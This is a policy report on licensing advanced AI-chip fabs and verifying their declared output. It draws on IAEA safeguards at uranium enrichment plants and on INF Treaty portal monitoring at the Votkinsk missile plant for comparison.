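# Licensing advanced chip fabs and checking what they declare

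## How AI chips are made and what a fab could declare

AI accelerators are chips built to train and run artificial-intelligence models, and only a few factories in the world, called fabs, can make the most advanced ones. Because there are so few, some proposals for international limits on AI would require each of these fabs to hold a licence and declare its output. The declaration would cover how many wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) the fab processes, which products it makes and for whom, and inspectors would be admitted to check it. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors do similar work at uranium enrichment plants. No treaty has set up such a system for chips. Whether one could work depends a good deal on what a fab records about its output and which other companies hold records that inspectors could compare with the fab's.

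### From order to shipment

AI accelerators are usually designed by companies that own no fab. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, distinguishes these "fabless" designers, such as Nvidia and AMD, from foundries, which manufacture other firms' designs, and from integrated manufacturers such as Intel, which mostly build their own. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The designer sends the foundry a layout file, which describes the chip's complete geometry, and an order for a number of wafers. Both companies keep the file and the contract.

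The foundry uses the layout to prepare a mask set, the patterned plates that print the circuit onto the wafer layer by layer. Each design needs its own set. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, an advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first version of a design rarely goes into production, so one product can need several sets before it goes on sale. Masks are useful to an inspector because they are few and expensive, though a list of masks will be longer than the list of products.

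Production begins with the wafer start, when a blank wafer enters the line. Wafers move in lots, usually of 25, which share a carrier and a route through the factory. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Each lot returns repeatedly to the same kinds of machine. ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, gives manufacturing times of 12 weeks to more than six months and says final assembly and test can add four to eight weeks.

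The fab's software, called a manufacturing execution system, logs every step. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026), a study of production delays, uses a log from a Seagate factory that has 10,865 records for only 22 lots, or nearly 500 per lot. Each record covers one lot at one step and divides the time spent there into processing, waiting, transport, holds, rework and other parts. The Seagate plant uses 200 mm wafers, an older size, and a leading-edge fab probably logs more. Inventing a consistent history for a lot that never existed, or erasing the history of a real one, would therefore mean faking or deleting hundreds of records. This would still be possible, because the operator runs the software.

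A fab also holds a large stock of unfinished wafers at all times, because the process takes months. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines this stock, the work in progress, as all the lots between the first step and the last. Its size is the number of wafers started per month multiplied by the months each spends in the line. A company that starts 180,000 wafers a month and takes three months over each has about 540,000 in process, or some 21,600 lots. The wafers shipped in a given month were started months earlier, so an inspector who compares that month's shipments with its starts is comparing different wafers.

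When a wafer leaves the line, electrical probes test each die, the rectangle of circuitry that will become one chip or part of one. The foundry or a separate test house records a map of working and failed dies, which the designer normally receives. A saw then cuts up the wafer, and the working dies go to a packaging plant, where machines mount them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC's CoWoS is the best-known process for this. The packaging plant records the dies and memory stacks it receives and the packages it finishes, and the memory maker keeps its own record of the stacks it ships.

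The plant that finishes the dies may be in another country. Dies from the first wafer of Blackwell accelerators made at TSMC's Arizona fab still had to go to Taiwan for finishing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. After final test, the accelerators go to the designer or to a firm that builds servers. Nvidia named Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Dallas for its American production. By this stage the foundry generally has no record of the end user, but the designer and its distributors do.

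Much of this information already leaves the fab. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes an online service where customers can look up data on wafer fabrication, yield, packaging, testing and transport at any hour. Each customer can see only its own data. A declaration would therefore require little information that the foundry does not already compile. However, it would let one outside body see every customer's data together, which would be new and which customers would resist.

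### Counting good dies

The basic sum is short:

good dies = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies on finished wafers that work. Dies per wafer follows from geometry, and a common approximation, of the kind behind the online calculator at AnySilicon, is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ⁄ 4S − πd ⁄ √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second takes away the partial dies that the round edge cuts off.

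For a large accelerator die of 800 mm² on a standard 300 mm wafer, the first term is 70,686 ⁄ 800, or 88.4, and the second is 942.5 ⁄ 40, or 23.6. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 64 whole dies. At 60% yield about 38 of them work, so 1,000 wafer starts produce roughly 38,000 good dies. The number of accelerators may be lower because some use more than one die. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large dies in each package.

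The two multipliers differ in how far an inspector could trust them. de Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several approximations with exact counts for dies of different areas and shapes, and supplied coefficients that bring them close enough. In any case nobody need rely on an approximation, because anyone holding the layout or a finished wafer can simply count. Yield is harder. It changes as a process matures, and it depends on the size of the die. The textbook supplement *Integrated Circuit Cost* gives the relation as

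yield = 1 ⁄ (1 + D × A ⁄ 2)²

with D the number of defects per unit of area and A the area of the die. A yield of 60% on an 800 mm² die implies about 0.07 defects per square centimetre. On a 100 mm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, the same defect density gives a yield of 93%, and since 640 such dies fit on a wafer, close to 600 good ones. The yield that a fab achieves on one product therefore cannot simply stand in for the yield on another. Designers also sell dies with a few faulty sections switched off as cheaper versions, which makes "good" partly a commercial decision. If the true yield on the accelerator is 65% and the operator declares 60%, the sum is short by about three dies a wafer.

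### One line, many products

Chipmakers group their processes into nodes, with names such as 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes that these labels mark generations of technology, not the physical size of every feature. One node can be used to make different kinds of chip. TSMC's annual report names flagship phone processors and the newest AI accelerators together as the products driving its 2nm and 3nm nodes. Server processors and networking chips are made on such lines too. The machines are largely the same for each product, but the mask set and the recipe change.

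So neither the building nor the node shows what a fab is making. Its product mix, the division of output among designs and customers, has to be learned another way. At a foundry that mix is complicated: TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, 68% of its revenue came from what it calls high-performance computing and 21% from smartphones, but Market Business News points out that high-performance computing is a wider category than AI.

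A declaration of wafer starts alone would leave a wide range of possible accelerator output. A total of 180,000 wafers a month could produce anywhere from no accelerator dies, if all the wafers carried phone processors, to about 6.8 million good ones, if all carried 800 mm² accelerator dies at 60% yield.

Products also move between fabs. TSMC coordinates its largest fabs through a central management system, which it advertises as making it cheaper to requalify a product (approve it for production at another fab). It is converting some 5nm equipment to 3nm work. A list of equipment and capacity would go out of date within months.

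Packaging is better evidence of a chip's use than wafer processing is. TSMC uses CoWoS to join processors to HBM for high-performance computing, and a different process, InFO, to stack phone processors with ordinary memory. A die that goes into a CoWoS line is very unlikely to be a phone chip. It might still not be an AI accelerator, and the packaging evidence is available only after the die has left the fab, perhaps for another company's plant.

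### Who can make them in late 2026

TSMC makes the vast majority of advanced logic dies, which do the calculating. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge lines, and China's SMIC makes AI chips on older equipment. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The evidence for capacity figures is much weaker than this short list suggests. TSMC's *Fab Capacity* gives a company-wide total of more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025. Monthly figures by node come mostly from press reports with unnamed sources, such as TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), which repeats a report from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. For other companies, the table uses a consultancy's list, Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026*, which gives rough totals for whole sites.

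| Company and site | Relevant output | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, mainly Fab 18 in Tainan | 3nm logic | Nearly 150,000 in the first half of 2026; 180,000 possible by early in the fourth quarter (TrendForce) |
| TSMC, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2nm logic | 50,000–60,000 in the first half; over 80,000 possible by early in the fourth quarter (TrendForce) |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 4nm logic | In volume production since late 2024; no figure |
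| Samsung, Pyeongtaek | Logic and memory | About 650,000, all products together (Blackridge Research) |
| Intel, Ocotillo, Arizona | Logic, mostly Intel's own designs | About 60,000–80,000 (Blackridge Research) |
| SMIC, Shanghai | Logic, mostly older nodes | About 200,000–250,000 (Blackridge Research) |
| SK Hynix, Icheon and Cheongju | HBM and other memory | About 600,000, all memory together (Blackridge Research) |

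Only the TSMC rows come close to measuring what matters for a treaty. The Samsung and SK Hynix totals do not separate HBM from other memory. Even for TSMC, the sources disagree. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put 3nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, while TrendForce's sources put starts at nearly 150,000 in the same quarter. Part of the gap may be the difference between what a line could process and what entered it. TSMC's annual report attributes a capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year to four large fabs, but its website attributes the same figure to six.

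In *The chip landscape*, the OECD found that the two main commercial datasets on chip fabs often contradict the companies. Samsung's foundry business advertised 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8nm processes, among others, but one dataset listed only 3 and 8nm from that group, and the other only 3 and 5nm. The first dataset tends to overstate leading-edge capacity because it assigns each fab a single node, often the finest the fab can produce. The OECD also thinks that actual Chinese capacity is probably higher than its estimates. IAPS, which favours tight export controls, expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to reach only 1–2% of what US companies produce.

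The list will also grow. At TSMC's October 2026 investor call, chief executive C.C. Wei gave dates for further 3nm production (NOWnews, *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*): a new Tainan fab in the first half of 2027, the second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027, and another fab in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028.

### Four questions for an inspector

The operator's log is the main record of how many wafers a fab processed, but outsiders hold other records. TSMC buys its blank wafers from several suppliers, each of which knows what it delivered. Fabs also use blanks to test and calibrate machines, so deliveries will exceed production starts. A fab's equipment also limits how many wafers it can process. Before 3nm production began, SemiAnalysis estimated that ten extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers, could support about 15,000 such wafers a month. At that rate,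 180,000 wafers a month would need 120 machines. Newer machines are faster, so the ratio would need regular updating.

Counting a fab's wafers or machines cannot show which chip designs the wafers carried. That evidence is in the layout files, mask sets, wafer-test maps and finished dies. Designers regard most of this as their most valuable secret, so more conclusive evidence will be harder to get.

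Every chip order has a customer that the fab could declare, but the name on the contract may belong to an intermediary. Foundries also treat customers' names as confidential. TSMC's annual report identifies its two largest customers, who accounted for 19% and 17% of revenue in 2025, only as A and B.

The following sections deal mainly with wafers, designs and customers at known sites, and records from those sites are little help in finding a fab that nobody has declared. An undeclared fab has to be found through its suppliers. This approach is promising for the most advanced nodes, because only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and IAPS puts the price of one at up to nearly $400 million. Older lithography machines are harder to track. IAPS reports that Huawei obtained some through networks of affiliated companies, and the OECD mentions cases in which commercial databases added investments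 in Chinese fabs only after the press had reported them.

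## IAEA safeguards at uranium enrichment plants

Nobody can tell from outside a uranium enrichment plant whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material, just as nobody can tell from outside a fab which chips it is making. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has worked on this problem at centrifuge plants since the 1980s, using methods it calls safeguards.

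### Why one plant can make fuel or bombs

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% U-235, and a bomb needs around 90%. To raise the share, enrichment plants feed uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas when heated, into centrifuges. These spin the gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in U-235. Because one machine enriches the gas so little, the operator pipes many together in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas up to the next. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, modelled machines that need eleven such stages to get from 0.71% to about 5%. The depleted gas, called tails,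 leaves at the other end of the cascade.

Centrifuges have no built-in limit on enrichment. An operator can enrich 5% uranium further by feeding it into another cascade, and by then most of the work of reaching 90% is done. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are U-235. Reaching 3.5% means removing roughly 800 of the others (ignoring the U-235 lost in the tails), and going from there to 90% means removing fewer than 200 more. The industry measures this effort in separative work units (SWU). In *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a set of slides for a class at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Boyer (2014) calculated that producing 25 kg of U-235 in 90% uranium takes about 5,400 SWU starting from natural uranium, but less than 2,000 starting from 3.5%.

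A commercial plant rated at 1 million SWU a year does 5,400 SWU of work in two days. Making bomb material there would take longer, because the operator would have to rearrange pipes between cascades, and cascades built for low enrichment waste some of their capacity at high enrichment. Goldston and colleagues still thought the operator might make the change and produce the first bomb's worth of material in only days.

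### Three violations and two deadlines

*International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (IAEA, 2019) describes three activities that inspectors have to detect. An operator might remove declared uranium, which is diversion. It might run undeclared uranium through the plant and remove undeclared product at the ordinary enrichment level. Or it might enrich uranium above the declared maximum, especially to 20% or more, which the IAEA classifies as highly enriched. The last two are forms of misuse.

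A missing cylinder of declared uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but undeclared feed does not, because the operator never recorded it. The nearest equivalent in a fab would be a lot of wafers that the operator starts and never logs. In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) explain that an operator would want more low-enriched uranium than it declares because the extra could feed a second, hidden set of centrifuges, which would then have much less work to do.

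The IAEA has attached numbers to these aims. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, a guide from two US national laboratories, give them as follows:

- for natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, inspectors should detect the diversion of 75 kg of U-235 within one year;
- for highly enriched uranium, they should detect the production and diversion of 25 kg of U-235 within one month.

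Each amount is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The deadlines are based on estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the deadlines in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

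The yearly goal of detecting a loss of 75 kg of U-235 amounts to noticing the loss of one or two cylinders at a plant that may handle thousands. In Boyer and colleagues' model plant, each product cylinder holds about 69 kg of U-235 and each cylinder of natural feed holds about 57 kg.

### From the design drawings to the yearly count

A state with a full safeguards agreement must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build an enrichment plant, and fuller details later on a standard questionnaire. The questionnaire covers the plant's purpose and capacity, its layout, the route uranium takes through it and the operator's accounting procedures. Inspectors then visit, sometimes monthly during construction, to compare the building with the drawings and look for features that the drawings omit. These visits may start before any concrete is poured. The IAEA checks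 the design again at least once a year for the rest of the plant's life. Durst and colleagues advise designers to keep the pipes visible and colour-coded, so that inspectors can trace them from end to end, and to avoid basements next to the centrifuge hall, which would attract suspicion.

The design also determines how the accounts work. The IAEA divides the plant into material balance areas, and in each one it must be possible to measure every transfer in or out and count the material inside. A typical plant has one area for storage and another for the enrichment process. Within these areas, the IAEA picks key measurement points where it can check flows and stocks, such as the scales where the operator weighs cylinders.

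The plant operator records the gross and net weight, uranium content and U-235 content of every batch, along with calibration data for the instruments used. The state's nuclear authority sends reports based on these records to the IAEA. Inspectors check the reports against the records, then the records against the cylinders. They count the cylinders, read their identification numbers, weigh a sample of them, and hold gamma-ray detectors against the steel to estimate the enrichment of the uranium inside. They also take uranium from a smaller number of cylinders for laboratory analysis.

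Portable detectors and laboratory analysis catch different frauds. Detectors are quick but less precise. For cylinders of natural feed, the IAEA's target for random error is 10% with a portable detector and 0.2% in the laboratory. A detector will therefore expose an empty cylinder declared as full, which the IAEA calls a gross defect. Only laboratory analysis will expose an operator who removes a little uranium from every cylinder, a bias defect.

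Checking every cylinder would cost too much, so inspectors choose cylinders at random. They aim to have every shipment and receipt available for checking and to verify at least 20% of the flow. Boyer and colleagues calculated how many measurements inspectors would need for a 50% chance of detecting a diversion. At a plant of 3 million SWU a year, which handles about 1,640 cylinders, they would need 429, including 119 in the laboratory. At 9 million SWU a year they would need 1,284, including 356 in the laboratory, a number of laboratory measurements the team thought prohibitive.

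Inspectors usually come every month. Once a year they also verify the whole stock, which can take ten inspectors five working days at a large plant, according to Durst and colleagues. The plant keeps running because stopping the centrifuges is uneconomic, so inspectors watch the operator replace the cylinders attached to the process with ones the inspectors have already verified.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material twice. The most common seal is a metal cap over a cylinder's valve and drain plug. An intact seal shows that the contents have not changed since the last check. Inspectors replace hundreds of seals at the yearly count, mostly on cylinders of tails, which accumulate on site for years. The IAEA often sets up cameras during the yearly count to watch cylinders going to and from the process, but operators and governments normally refuse to have them in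 the centrifuge hall.

### Surprise visits and swipe samples

An operator who knows the dates of monthly inspections can misbehave between them, so the IAEA has added short-notice random inspections, three to six a year according to Durst and colleagues. These rely on a "mailbox", a record in which the operator enters the details of each cylinder soon after filling or disconnecting it, and which the operator cannot change afterwards. The operator then keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time, so an inspector who arrives unexpectedly can pick one from the list and measure it. Because the operator must make each entry before knowing whether anyone will check it, every false entry risks detection. The IAEA estimates that this achieves the same verification with fewer inspection days. The mailbox also helps detect undeclared feed, because the operator must explain any cylinder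 that inspectors find on the floor but not in the mailbox.

Inspectors have taken swipe samples at enrichment plants since 1996 to detect high enrichment. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory analyses the particles that stick. Small releases of UF6 are hard to avoid, and the analysis is precise enough to identify bomb-grade particles in a plant that has declared only 5%. Marvin Miller, whose review Cochran reproduces, wrote that swipe sampling had dramatically improved the IAEA's ability to detect such production. The technique has two weaknesses. Particles can be left over from a site's earlier work, as Boyer warned his class, and an operator who secretly makes extra uranium at the declared enrichment will leave particles that look normal.

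### Into the centrifuge hall

Inspectors have to see the cascades in person to be sure that nobody has re-piped them. Plant operators resisted this because the design of a good centrifuge is a commercial secret. It is also the knowledge that a country seeking a bomb would most want, so governments had reason to worry about what inspectors might learn.

In the early 1980s, six countries negotiated a compromise through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. They were Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco, and the United States, Japan and Australia. Routine inspections, in which cylinders are weighed and measured, would stay outside the cascade hall. Inspectors would also make a limited number of unannounced visits inside it, which the IAEA calls limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors make these visits between 4 and 14 times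 a year, and the operator normally has two hours to let them in. Some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

The arrangement depends on inspectors being able to detect misuse without seeing the plant's secrets. Evidence of misuse, such as an extra connection, cascades joined in series or a cylinder where none should be, is in the pipework between machines, while the secrets are in the rotors, bearings and other parts inside the casings. Durst and colleagues stress to designers that the IAEA does not need to verify those internal details. Inspectors follow an agreed route through the hall and compare what they see with reference photographs. The photographs stay at the plant in a locked enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority, so neither can open it without the other finding out. Operators may also hide instrument displays, and may cover equipment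 where restricting the inspectors' route would not protect the secret well enough.

The IAEA, the operator and the national authority negotiate a written agreement for each plant, called the facility attachment. It can specify which instruments inspectors bring, how often they use them and where they may place a camera. The negotiated terms sometimes fall short of the IAEA's own criteria. For example, the criteria provide for taking gas samples inside the hall, but Durst and colleagues report that operators seldom allow it, and inspectors rely on swipes and other sampling points instead.

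A fab would be harder to treat this way, because there the secret and the evidence are the same thing, the chip design.

### Material unaccounted for

The central calculation is a stock-take:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of U-235, receives 11,700 kg, ships 11,650 kg as product and tails, and counts 1,030 kg at the end. Its material unaccounted for is 20 kg. Theft could explain the gap, but every weighing and laboratory result has some error, and uranium also settles in pipes, traps and crevices, where it is hard to measure. The IAEA has to decide whether 20 kg is more than error would explain.

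Boyer and colleagues state that the IAEA expects an enrichment plant's yearly material balance to have a standard deviation of 0.2%, which they apply to the U-235 in the year's feed. In their model, the error in kilograms therefore grows in proportion to the plant's feed, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

A plant with a capacity of 1 million SWU a year that makes 4.5% enriched fuel and leaves 0.3% U-235 in its tails needs about 1,640 tonnes of natural uranium a year, which contain 11.7 tonnes of U-235. One standard deviation is 0.2% of that U-235, or 23.4 kg.

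An inspectorate that accepts one false alarm in twenty will raise the alarm when the figure passes 1.65 standard deviations. A real loss has to be larger than this, because error may happen to run the other way and hide part of it. For the alarm to go off 19 times out of 20, the loss must be another 1.65 standard deviations higher, which makes 3.3 in all:

smallest loss reliably detected ≈ 3.3 × 23.4 kg ≈ 77 kg

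A plant of this size is about the largest at which yearly accounting can reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity, since its detection threshold is 77 kg. At five times the size, the feed contains 58.5 tonnes of U-235, one standard deviation is 117 kg, and the threshold is about 385 kg, or five significant quantities. The plants that Boyer and colleagues consider leave slightly more U-235 in the tails and make 5% fuel, so they need more feed for the same work. On their assumptions, a 1-million-SWU plant would take in 13.1 tonnes of U-235, and the threshold would be 87 kg. For their largest plant, of 9 million SWU, they give a standard deviation of 236 kg, which puts the threshold at 3.3 times that, about 780 kg, or more than ten significant quantities.

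Measurement error can also make an honest operator appear to be missing uranium. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA may ask for extra checks when the unexplained amount approaches 75 kg. If it stays at or above that level, the agency may declare an anomaly and report it to its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it. At a plant of 1 million SWU, 75 kg is more than three standard deviations, so chance alone would almost never produce it. At 5 million SWU, it is less than two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the errors are random and centred on zero, an honest plant of that size would show an apparent loss of 75 kg or more about one year in four.

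Better measurement helps only up to a point. Under the international targets that Boyer and colleagues used, weighing is already accurate to about 0.05%, while laboratory analysis of tails is accurate to 0.5%. According to ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, the IAEA derives these targets from more than 30 years of its own measurements paired with the values that states declared. The latest edition dates from 2022. Accounting on this scale works as well as it does because uranium is a single substance that anyone can weigh, whereas the yield of a chip line can normally vary by several percentage points.

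### What the critics say

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's detection deadlines are too long. The IAEA estimates that a state needs one to three weeks to turn highly enriched uranium from a chemical compound such as UF6 into finished weapon parts, or seven to ten days if it starts with metal. The goal for detecting the diversion is one month, so an operator could finish before the deadline passed. Faster inspection would only partly solve this, because even detection within a week would leave diplomats hardly any time to act, as Cochran also pointed out. He added that tight budgets and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

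He also thought the quantities were too large, and proposed cutting the figures for bomb-usable material by a factor of about eight. His argument about low-enriched uranium seems to me the stronger of the two, and Boyer's slides support it.

Cochran calculated that 375 kg of 20% enriched uranium, which contains one significant quantity (75 kg of U-235), would yield about 80 kg of 93.5% uranium after further enrichment. That is three significant quantities of bomb material, which the IAEA counts in units of 25 kg of U-235. Boyer described a hidden plant of 2,900 centrifuges, about the size of Iran's at Fordow, that would produce 25 kg of U-235 in bomb-grade uranium in 140 days. It would need 1,916 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.5%, less than one product cylinder holds. That much UF6 contains about 45 kg of U-235, well under the 75 kg that inspectors aim to detect.

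Critics worry most about hidden plants, because centrifuges are small and use little power. Miller estimated that a plant able to make 25 kg of 90% uranium a year would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square metres. It would also release very little, since centrifuges work under vacuum and a leak mostly lets air in. In 2005 he judged that the IAEA could not detect it if a declared plant made more low-enriched uranium than it reported. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and run undeclared feed between monthly inspections. The IAEA introduced random inspections and the mailbox partly to close this gap.

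Breakout, in which a state openly or abruptly turns a declared plant to bomb production, poses a different problem because even prompt detection may be of little use. Goldston and colleagues modelled a plant of 4 million SWU a year with eight identical units. If the operator re-piped one unit and kept the other seven making uranium enriched to 5% to feed it, the plant could produce 12 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a month, or 17 if it could also draw on ten days of stored product. These figures exclude the time needed to re-pipe the unit, and the team offered them only as a rough guide.

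### The IAEA's replies

The IAEA's main tool for finding hidden plants is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must declare not only its uranium but also every building on its nuclear sites, its research on the fuel cycle, its factories for centrifuge parts, and its imports and exports of listed equipment. Outsiders might likewise find an undeclared fab through its suppliers. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site, and other declared locations, and take swipe samples there, with two hours' notice if they are already on the site for other work and 24 hours' notice otherwise. Operators may still shield secrets through "managed access", provided that the state says in advance what it will shield and why.

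An IAEA leaflet from about 2021 counted 136 states with the Additional Protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. But a state can still hide activities under the protocol, and the IAEA has to know where to look for them. The protocol can also weaken checks at declared plants, because the IAEA can inspect them less intensively once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared activities. Boyer and colleagues modelled this as a drop in the chance of detection from 50% to 20%, which cuts the yearly measurements at a 3-million-SWU plant from 429 to 153.

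At declared plants, the IAEA uses instruments that work when no inspector is present. One of these, the on-line enrichment monitor, has a gamma-ray detector fixed to a pipe outside the centrifuge hall, which measures how much U-235 is in the passing gas. Pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of gas, and dividing the amount of U-235 by this total gives the enrichment. In January 2016, the IAEA announced that it was using the monitor in Iran to verify the limits Iran had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. Goldston and colleagues' model plant would need 24 such monitors. An earlier type had a mixed record, and the British plant at Capenhurst had removed its monitor by 2019 and was waiting for a replacement.

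An enrichment monitor alone cannot measure how much uranium is passing, so engineers have proposed combining it with readings from the scales under the feed and product cylinders, and with automatic stations that weigh and measure each cylinder on its way in or out. Together these would give a nearly continuous uranium balance for each unit. Because the scales belong to the operator, Goldston and colleagues wanted flow meters under the IAEA's own seal. They also found that an operator could evade the whole system more simply by telling the IAEA that a unit was down for maintenance and re-piping it while the monitors showed nothing. Their remedies included sealing the ports needed for re-piping and installing cameras whose software reports a change in the pipes without releasing the picture.

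Operators also object to sending live production data abroad. Goldston and colleagues suggested that each instrument might transmit only two bits every six hours, one indicating whether it was working and the other whether someone should come and look. Alarms would have to be extremely rare, or both sides would stop taking them seriously. After a real alarm, inspectors could demand entry to the hall within two hours, and if the operator refused, the IAEA's director general could convene the Board of Governors within hours.

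Unannounced visits without such instruments suit only small plants. Boyer and colleagues concluded that these visits work where an operator would need 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, and a large plant would need far less time.

### Who lets the inspectors in

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. However, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer facilities voluntarily, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about those it selects. Limits on AI chips would need to bind at least the United States and China, and the enrichment regime is a weaker precedent for these two countries than for states such as Germany or Japan.

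Funding limits safeguards everywhere. The IAEA wrote in its leaflet that funding had not kept up with demand, and it presents remote monitoring partly as a way to spend fewer days on site.

All of these measures also depend on the government's continued consent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the following month Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

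## Resident inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant

American inspectors spent years outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk without the right to go in, whereas IAEA inspectors gained limited access to centrifuge halls. The Americans were there under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. The treaty required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and make no more. For up to 13 years, each country could also keep inspectors at the gate of one of the other's plants to check that no banned missile came out, a method known as portal monitoring.

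### A banned missile and its near twin

The treaty's main Soviet target was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 km. Workers at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km east of Moscow, had assembled SS-20s and were still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with too long a range for the treaty to cover. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar railcars, in canisters of similar size and weight. American negotiators worried that an SS-20 might leave in an SS-25 canister.

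The treaty dealt with this partly by limiting how alike the missiles could be. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* bans the production of any stage of an intermediate-range missile, with one exception. A country could build a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, provided that the two were not interchangeable and that no other stage looked alike. The second stages therefore had to differ. The SS-20's was 2.87 m long and the SS-25's was 3.07 m.

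The 20 cm difference was large enough to measure, but not by a wide margin. Under a supplementary agreement of December 1989, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, measurements of treaty missiles could differ from the declared figure by up to 3%. An SS-20's second stage could therefore measure up to 2.96 m, and an SS-25's as little as 2.98 m if the same tolerance applied to it.

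The right to monitor gates covered any plant that assembled missiles with such a look-alike stage, and Votkinsk was the only one. The United States had no such plant, so in return it allowed monitoring at the gates of Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. After the treaty's second year, both countries would lose the right if neither assembled a missile with a look-alike stage for 12 straight months.

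The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first, of missile bases, depots and repair sites, but not of production plants. Inspectors could therefore check what Votkinsk was making only at its gate.

### What happened at the gate

The inspection protocol limited the ways in and out of the site to make it easy to watch. The host had to maintain an agreed perimeter and send every vehicle that could hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, through one portal with at most one road and one rail line. The site could have no more than two other exits, which the inspectors could fit with sensors, and aircraft could land inside only in an emergency. Votkinsk had one road, one rail line and no other exit.

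Before a large, heavy shipment reached the portal, Soviet officials had to declare whether it contained a missile or stage at least as big and heavy as the banned ones. The protocol let inspectors weigh and measure any departing vehicle, and they had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold one. If a vehicle was big enough but the Soviets declared that it held no missile, inspectors could look inside. The Soviets then had to show that any large container or covered object was not a missile.

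For a declared missile, inspectors could weigh the canister, measure it from the outside, and X-ray the contents to find the length and diameter of the stages. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and measure the stages with the missile still inside, with a Soviet escort present throughout.

The inspectors chose which canisters to open, so the Soviets could not prepare particular missiles for inspection. The chance of finding a hidden SS-20 depended on how many missiles the plant shipped. If it shipped 40 in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings had a 20% chance of finding it. With five SS-20s the chance rises to 69%, and with ten to 92%. Random openings would probably miss a single missile but catch a serious attempt to rebuild the Soviet intermediate-range force, which would take many missiles because the Soviet Union had declared 826.

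The two governments changed the routine at Votkinsk in their 1989 agreement. The Soviets opened every railcar and every lorry with a cargo section at least 14 m long so that inspectors could look inside instead of weighing the vehicles. Either government could end this arrangement with six months' notice, and weighing would begin once both had agreed on the equipment.
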